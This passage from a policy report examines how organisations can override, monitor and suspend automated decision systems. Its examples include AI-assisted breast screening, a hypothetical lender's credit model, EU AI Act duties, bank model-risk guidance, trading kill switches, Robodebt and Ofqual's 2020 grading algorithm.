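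Warren and colleagues could not hide which opinion came from the AI, because its marks appeared on the images and the human reader's opinion was on paper. A centre could test the effect of knowing the source by redrawing both in the same style for a random share of panel cases, then comparing how often panels recalled women and how many had cancer. The effect may be small, as it was in Gaube and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays.

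Hiding the AI's marks from arbiters altogether would be a mistake. The Aberdeen safety check found cancers in 11 women. Arbiters had already reviewed four of them and decided not to recall them, but changed their decision after the AI flagged the cases. The London panels looked at the current and earlier images first, and only then at the AI's marks and the human reader's opinion. This order gives arbiters a chance to form their own view and still use the marks and the reader's opinion.

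### Fewer readings and a different mix

An AI second reader can leave human readers with too little practice. Suppose a British centre screens 30,000 women a year and has ten readers. With double reading, each reads 6,000 mammograms. With AI as second reader, each reads 3,000, plus about 720 panel cases if 12 per cent go to a two-person panel. That total is well below 5,000. The centre could move four readers to other work so that the remaining six read 5,000 each, but it would then have fewer people to arbitrate or cover for illness.

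If AI cleared the low-risk cases, the mix of images that readers see would also change. In PRAIM's AI group, 6.4 of every 1,000 women had cancer, compared with 15.7 of every 1,000 among those whose images the AI had not tagged as normal. A reader who saw only these images would see cancer more than twice as often, but would no longer see the easy images that remind them how varied normal breasts look.

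Readers may also need to relearn how readily to recall women. The older British study trained readers to use an earlier kind of detection software on sets of mammograms in which the share showing cancer fell from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. This was meant to get them used to dismissing the software's marks when cancer is rare. By contrast, when a programme removes most of the normal images, cancer becomes more common among those left for readers.

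The MASAI results suggest that readers get better at working with AI. The increase in cancer detection was 20 per cent in an early analysis of about 80,000 women and 29 per cent in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues think that practice and growing trust may explain the difference. These figures do not show how well the same people would read without the AI. A programme could measure this with a yearly test on old mammograms with known outcomes, with the AI switched off.

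### The EDITH trial

Britain is now testing two of the four roles in a much larger trial called EDITH. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days to ordinary double reading, AI as second reader, or AI that sorts cases into single and double reading. In the sorting group, readers know the AI's result, and cases with very high scores always go to arbitration, so someone other than the original readers considers them. MASAI left such cases to the readers.

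According to its registry entry, the trial was due to enrol its first participant on 1 May 2026, and by July it was listed as recruiting. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, so the main results are still years away. For a short period after a centre joins, two experts read each mammogram and may also consider the AI's result, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). This lets the centre check the software and gives readers time to get used to it.

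In *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, the government said that AI lets one specialist do a screening that now takes two, but this leaves out the arbitration panel. The trial will measure how often cases go to arbitration, and how readers' performance varies with their experience, the length of a batch and the time they have been working. It should give a much better estimate of how much of specialists' time AI saves, and some of the evidence on fatigue that employers in other fields lack.

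### Where nobody learns the right answer

Other organisations can copy double reading more easily than they can reproduce the evidence for it. A lender could have an officer decide each application without seeing the model's score, and send the case to a panel if the two disagree. The officer would not have to challenge anyone, and disagreeing would take no more effort than agreeing. But if they disagreed on 10 per cent of 1,200 daily applications, a two-person panel spending 15 minutes on each disputed case would need 120 × 2 × 15 = 3,600 minutes of staff time a day. That is the working time of about 12 officers, which is all the understaffed lender has.

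The lender would also struggle to know how much weight its panel should give the model. Warren and colleagues could count the cancers among dismissed cases because they had 39 months of follow-up for women the programme had sent home. A lender has no such record for applicants it refused, and Poland's employment offices had none for anyone. If a panel sides with the officer in nine cases out of ten, the officers may be good or the panel may be ignoring the model.

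A lender could still have experienced staff re-examine a sample of cases, as it would to judge its officers' overrides. That would at least expose careless dismissals. The sample should include cases where the officer and the model agreed, because no panel sees those. In breast screening, for example, many interval cancers follow two normal readings. Likewise, the care worker's case would never reach the panel if the officer relied on the same mistyped income as the model.

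## Who can stop the system instead of correcting one case?

An override changes one decision and leaves the system as it was. That is enough for a one-off mistake like the care worker's mistyped income. But if the model has a fault, it will keep making the same mistake, including on applications that no officer examines closely. Somebody has to notice the pattern and have the authority to get the model changed or take it out of use.

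### Finding a pattern in the overrides

Suppose a software update makes the lender's model ignore income from second jobs. Of the 6,000 people who apply in a week, 120 have two jobs, and the fault pushes 60 of them below the cutoff. The mistake is easy to miss because the income from the main job is correct. Officers spot it in 30 of these cases and approve the loans, but the lender refuses the other 30 people.

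With 29 officers at work, each sees about four applicants with two jobs a week and overrides the score of one. An officer makes about ten overrides a week in all, so that one does not stand out. The pattern is much easier to see when the lender pools everyone's records:

| Applicants | Applications in the week | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two jobs | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 5,880 | 270 | 4.6% |
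| All | 6,000 | 300 | 5% |

At the usual rate of 5 per cent, officers would have overridden the scores of about six applicants with two jobs, so 30 overrides are far too many to be a coincidence. Once the lender knows about the fault, it can also look for the 30 people it wrongly refused.

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), one US bank supervisor's version of guidance first issued in 2011, recommends that banks track why staff override a model and how those overrides turn out. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently outperform the model, often means the model needs revision.

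Pooling reveals only faults that officers notice at least some of the time. If they have under two minutes per file, as in the understaffed version of the lender, they may override so few of these scores that the two groups look alike. The records must also show which applicants have two jobs. A fault that affects everyone, like the quotas built into Poland's profiling formula, makes no group stand out.

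### What the AI Act requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A factory robot is probably safe when its arm stops moving, but the safe state for a credit model is less obvious. If the lender's software refuses everyone while the model is off, stopping the model would do more harm than the fault. Holding new applications in a queue for officers would be safer.

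Article 14 concerns what the product can do, while Article 26(5), in the European Commission's text, sets out when the deployer must stop using it. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Thirty wrongly refused loans might not meet that test, but they could if most applicants with two jobs were women and the fault amounted to discrimination.

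The duty to suspend falls on the organisation, and the article doesn't specify which employee may act, so a loan officer who discovers the fault cannot rely on it to switch off the model. She might argue that Article 26(2) gives her that power because it requires overseers to have the necessary authority. The lender could reply that she oversees individual decisions and somebody else oversees the model. If the lender has not decided who that is, the officer may assume that the risk department will act, while the risk department waits for the head of lending.

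It is also unclear when an organisation "has reason" to suspect a risk. If an officer tells her manager about the fault and the manager does not pass it on, the lender might claim that it did not know. A written procedure for reporting faults would make that claim harder to sustain. Regulators therefore have good reason to want one, though this may also give some employers a reason to avoid it.

Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following financial services law. A bank might also claim that this exception covers the duty to suspend, because both duties are in the same subparagraph, but the exception mentions only monitoring.

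### Effective challenge in US banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve addressed who can get a model changed by making *effective challenge* a guiding principle for managing model risk at banks. It defined this as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes, and said that it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

According to the FDIC's version, influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the bank and the support of senior management. The people who validate a model should be able to report problems to someone with the power to have them fixed. Until the bank has resolved any serious deficiencies they find, it should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints. One sign of influence is a record of models that the bank changed because of validators' findings. By that standard,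 a risk team that has raised 20 objections in three years without changing anything has little influence.

The FDIC also gives reasons not to rely on a model's users to point out its problems. They may keep quiet if a change would hurt their part of the business, and they are less likely to question results that benefit them. For example, loan officers who earn a bonus for lending volume would probably complain if the model ignored second incomes, but they might be slower to report that it counted every income twice.

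US supervisors replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but describes it more briefly. Challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change.

| | 2011 guidance, FDIC version | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
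| Incentives of challengers | Independence, pay and corporate culture | Independence |
| Sources of influence | Explicit authority, stature, support from senior management | Not specified |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Analysis of overrides | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Banks mainly concerned | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets of more than $30 billion |

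The 2026 guidance is not itself enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so banks must work out controls for them under their general risk management. A bank that uses a language model to recommend loan decisions therefore gets less specific advice than one that uses a conventional scoring model, although it probably has less experience of how its system fails.

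Even in its fuller 2011 form, effective challenge is mainly a way to improve models through review. Someone who finds a fault during daily work may need a faster procedure.

### Kill functions, line stops and stop-work authority

A faulty trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before a committee can meet. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) therefore requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill functionality*, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, calls this essential, particularly when an algorithm behaves unexpectedly, but does not require a single button for every kind of order.

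The regulation is much more specific than the AI Act about the people and procedures required for a stop button. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. The trader in charge of an algorithm monitors it in real time, and so does a risk control function that does not report to the trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds. The firm must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency outside trading hours.

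Firms need a written policy on using the kill function. They also need a way to shut down the algorithm itself and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. They must review and test these arrangements every year. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system automatically disables it until a designated employee switches it back on.

Toyota lets far more people initiate a stop on its assembly lines. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord or presses a button, and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area. If the problem is solved by then, the leader cancels the stop. Otherwise, the line halts. The worker doesn't have to be certain that the defect justifies stopping production, because the team leader looks at it before the line stops.

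In hazardous industries, employers often give every worker *stop-work authority*, the right to halt a task that looks dangerous. US rules require this on offshore oil and gas facilities for work that poses an imminent danger, and workers must be able to use it without fear of reprisal. A designated person on the facility then decides when work may resume, and that decision must be documented.

In these examples, the more people who can start a stop, the less it usually interrupts. An offshore worker halts one task and a Toyota worker at first only calls for help, while only a few people can cancel all of a trading firm's orders. A lender could let any officer hold a suspicious kind of application for a day, but allow only a senior person in the risk department to suspend the whole model.

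Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well such powers work. The EU trading regulation does not require firms to publish how often they use the kill function, and a count would be ambiguous anyway, because a firm that never used it in a year might have either reliable algorithms or staff who were afraid to use it. A supervisor would learn more by checking how long past faults ran after somebody first noticed them.

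Several things discourage people from stopping a system. They see the losses from a stop immediately, such as cars not built or loans not approved, but may never see the harm it prevented. Continuing requires no decision, and the US accident investigators found that first officers were especially likely to leave a captain's failure to act unchallenged. Managers who have promised savings from a system have more reason to keep it running.

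### Years of warnings about Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years despite warnings from staff, lawyers and a tribunal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated why, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

The central fault was *income averaging*. By law, benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data often covered a whole year. If recipients did not explain a mismatch between their tax and benefit records, or confirmed the annual figure, the system spread the income evenly across the period. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system could then bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

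Before Robodebt, officers treated the same kind of mismatch as a reason to investigate, and checked about 20,000 files a year. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with minimal staff involvement. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through its online system.

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy. The table draws on the overview and on the *Summary of the report* by the Attorney-General's Department.

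| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubted that averaging complied with the law | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and claimed that no new law was needed |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt | Human Services did not appeal, but kept using averaging |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report | The head of Human Services decided that PwC should not deliver it |
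| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concluded that the law did not permit averaging | Social Services never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | In November, the government announced that it would stop relying on them alone |

The tribunal could set aside a debt, much as a reviewer can override a score. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each case by looking for other evidence of what that person had earned, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. The rulings were easier to ignore because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In 2019, when one recipient took her case to the Federal Court, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging.

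Staff had raised concerns about robodebt from the start. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Other public servants told the royal commission that they felt silenced, and some left. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, the commission found that people often saw criticism as delaying government policy, and that employees felt unable to raise risks because senior leaders were intimidating.

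Rank also mattered. An official in Social Services who had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017 asked to get outside legal advice, and her department declined. It commissioned the 2018 advice only after a more senior manager came to share her doubts, but that manager could not make the department act on the advice.

Human Services paused the scheme once, in January 2017, after widespread news coverage of wrong debts. The pause was meant to fix problems in how recipients experienced the system, and it did not end averaging. The Australian Public Service Commission later found that the department's head had caused averaging to resume that August, although she knew or ought to have known that the resulting debts might be inaccurate.

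An outside investigation also failed to stop the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and concluded that the system complied with the law, which ministers then cited to answer critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared four other people, including the former head of Human Services, of corrupt conduct.

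The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the people who could have stopped the scheme were also responsible for those savings. Giving ordinary staff formal power to stop it might not have been enough, since their superiors could have overruled them or misled them too. But someone senior would at least have had to reject a written objection and give reasons.

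The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback. It also recommended that Social Services finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not, which would have made it harder to let the 2018 advice lapse. It suggested that the government consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The recommendation does not mention a power to suspend them, so such a body might identify an unlawful scheme and still have to persuade the department to stop it.

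### Exam grades in 2020

In a simpler failure, Ofqual's algorithm for England's 2020 exam grades relied on schools' past results, so an exceptional student at a school with weak results could get a grade that was too low. The reductions fell disproportionately on disadvantaged students. Correcting one student's grade would not have helped others in the same position. The EDPS briefing is the only source here for the advisers' role.

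The external advisory group was better placed than an individual teacher to consider such patterns, but it had no power over the algorithm and could only try to persuade the regulator. Robodebt's critics at least worked in departments whose heads could have stopped the scheme.

After public protests, the government dropped the algorithm's grades within days of publishing the A-level results and gave students the grades their teachers had submitted. It could act that quickly partly because those grades already existed for every student. Human Services had no such alternative, because the savings it expected depended on having fewer staff to check debts. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries.

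### Making the authority usable

The lender can avoid some of these problems if, before a fault appears, it sets written triggers for a suspension, names a person who can order one, keeps enough staff to work without the model, and requires a separate decision to restart it.

Written triggers for deciding whether to stop the system spare staff an argument about whether a fault is serious enough. Triggers could include an unusual override rate in any group of applicants, a wrong score on a test file with a known answer, or legal advice that the model may be unlawful. The legal advice trigger would have required somebody to decide whether to stop Robodebt after each of the 2014 and 2018 opinions.

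The person who orders the suspension should not work in the lending department, whose bonuses depend on the number of loans. The head of risk might be suitable, with a named deputy for holidays and weekends. She should see the pooled override records directly instead of waiting for the head of lending to pass them on. Working outside lending is not enough if the chief executive who sets her bonus has promised investors savings from the model, so she should also be able to report a disputed suspension to the board.

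Manual capacity determines whether she can realistically use her authority. If assessing an application without a score takes 20 minutes, the lender's 29 officers can handle about 440 a day, and another 760 people will join the queue every day. After a week, the lender would be under enormous pressure to switch the model back on, whatever its faults. It could keep an older version of the model ready, or train staff in other departments to help. It should also practise for a shutdown, as trading firms must, because officers who have relied on scores for years may be slow without them.

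Nobody should restart the model without evidence that the fault is fixed. For the second-job problem, the risk department could rescore the week's 120 affected applications and check that the 60 wrong scores are now correct. It should then record who approved the restart and why. If the head of lending could restart the model alone, she might do so to clear a long queue while the model still ignored second incomes.

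Suspending a system doesn't correct its earlier decisions. To find the applicants the system wrongly refused, a lender needs to know which version of the model scored each application. Trading firms must likewise be able to trace every order to an algorithm. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which may be too short if a fault goes unnoticed for a year.

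### The cost of false alarms

The main objection to making a system easy to stop is that people will stop systems that work. Customers then wait unnecessarily, and after several false alarms managers may start to ignore real problems. This can happen even if staff never panic, because a lender that monitors many groups will see unusual override rates in some of them by chance.

Suppose the lender monitors 50 groups, each about the size of the group with two jobs, and officers normally override 5 per cent of scores. If the trigger is 6 overrides among a group's 24 applications in a day, it will produce a false alarm about once a month and would probably catch the second-job fault within two days. A trigger of 18 overrides among 120 applications in a week would produce a false alarm less than once in ten years. It would almost certainly catch the fault by the end of the first week, but by then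 the lender would have wrongly refused about 30 people.

The lender could use the daily trigger to start an investigation and the weekly one to start a suspension. An investigation takes one person perhaps an hour, so one false alarm a month is tolerable.

A more serious difficulty is that a faulty system can still be better than the alternative. Suppose officers working without scores would get 8 per cent of decisions wrong, or 480 a week. Even with the second-job fault, the model gets about 354 scores wrong a week (60 for applicants with two jobs and 294 for everyone else), and officers correct many of those. Turning the model off completely would therefore cause more mistakes. A hospital could face the same problem with software that misses one rare type of stroke but finds common ones faster than its doctors do.

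Partial suspension avoids most of this harm. If the lender turns off the model only for applicants with two jobs, officers will get about 10 of those 120 decisions wrong and the model will still get 294 other scores wrong, for a total of 304 errors. Assessing 24 applications a day by hand takes 480 minutes instead of about 173, a modest increase of roughly one officer's day of work. But partial suspension works only if the lender knows whom the fault affects. It would not have helped with Ofqual's algorithm or Robodebt's averaging, because the flaw was in the basic method.

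A time limit can make people more willing to stop a system on incomplete evidence. An officer's hold on applications from people with two jobs might last one working day unless the head of risk extends it. Officers who use the hold in good faith should have the same protection as those who make a careful override. When a longer suspension expires, the lender should require the head of risk to approve the restart, since an automatic restart would return a faulty model to use simply because people were busy. A hospital might let stroke-detection software restart automatically if leaving it off for another night would put more patients at risk than turning it back on.
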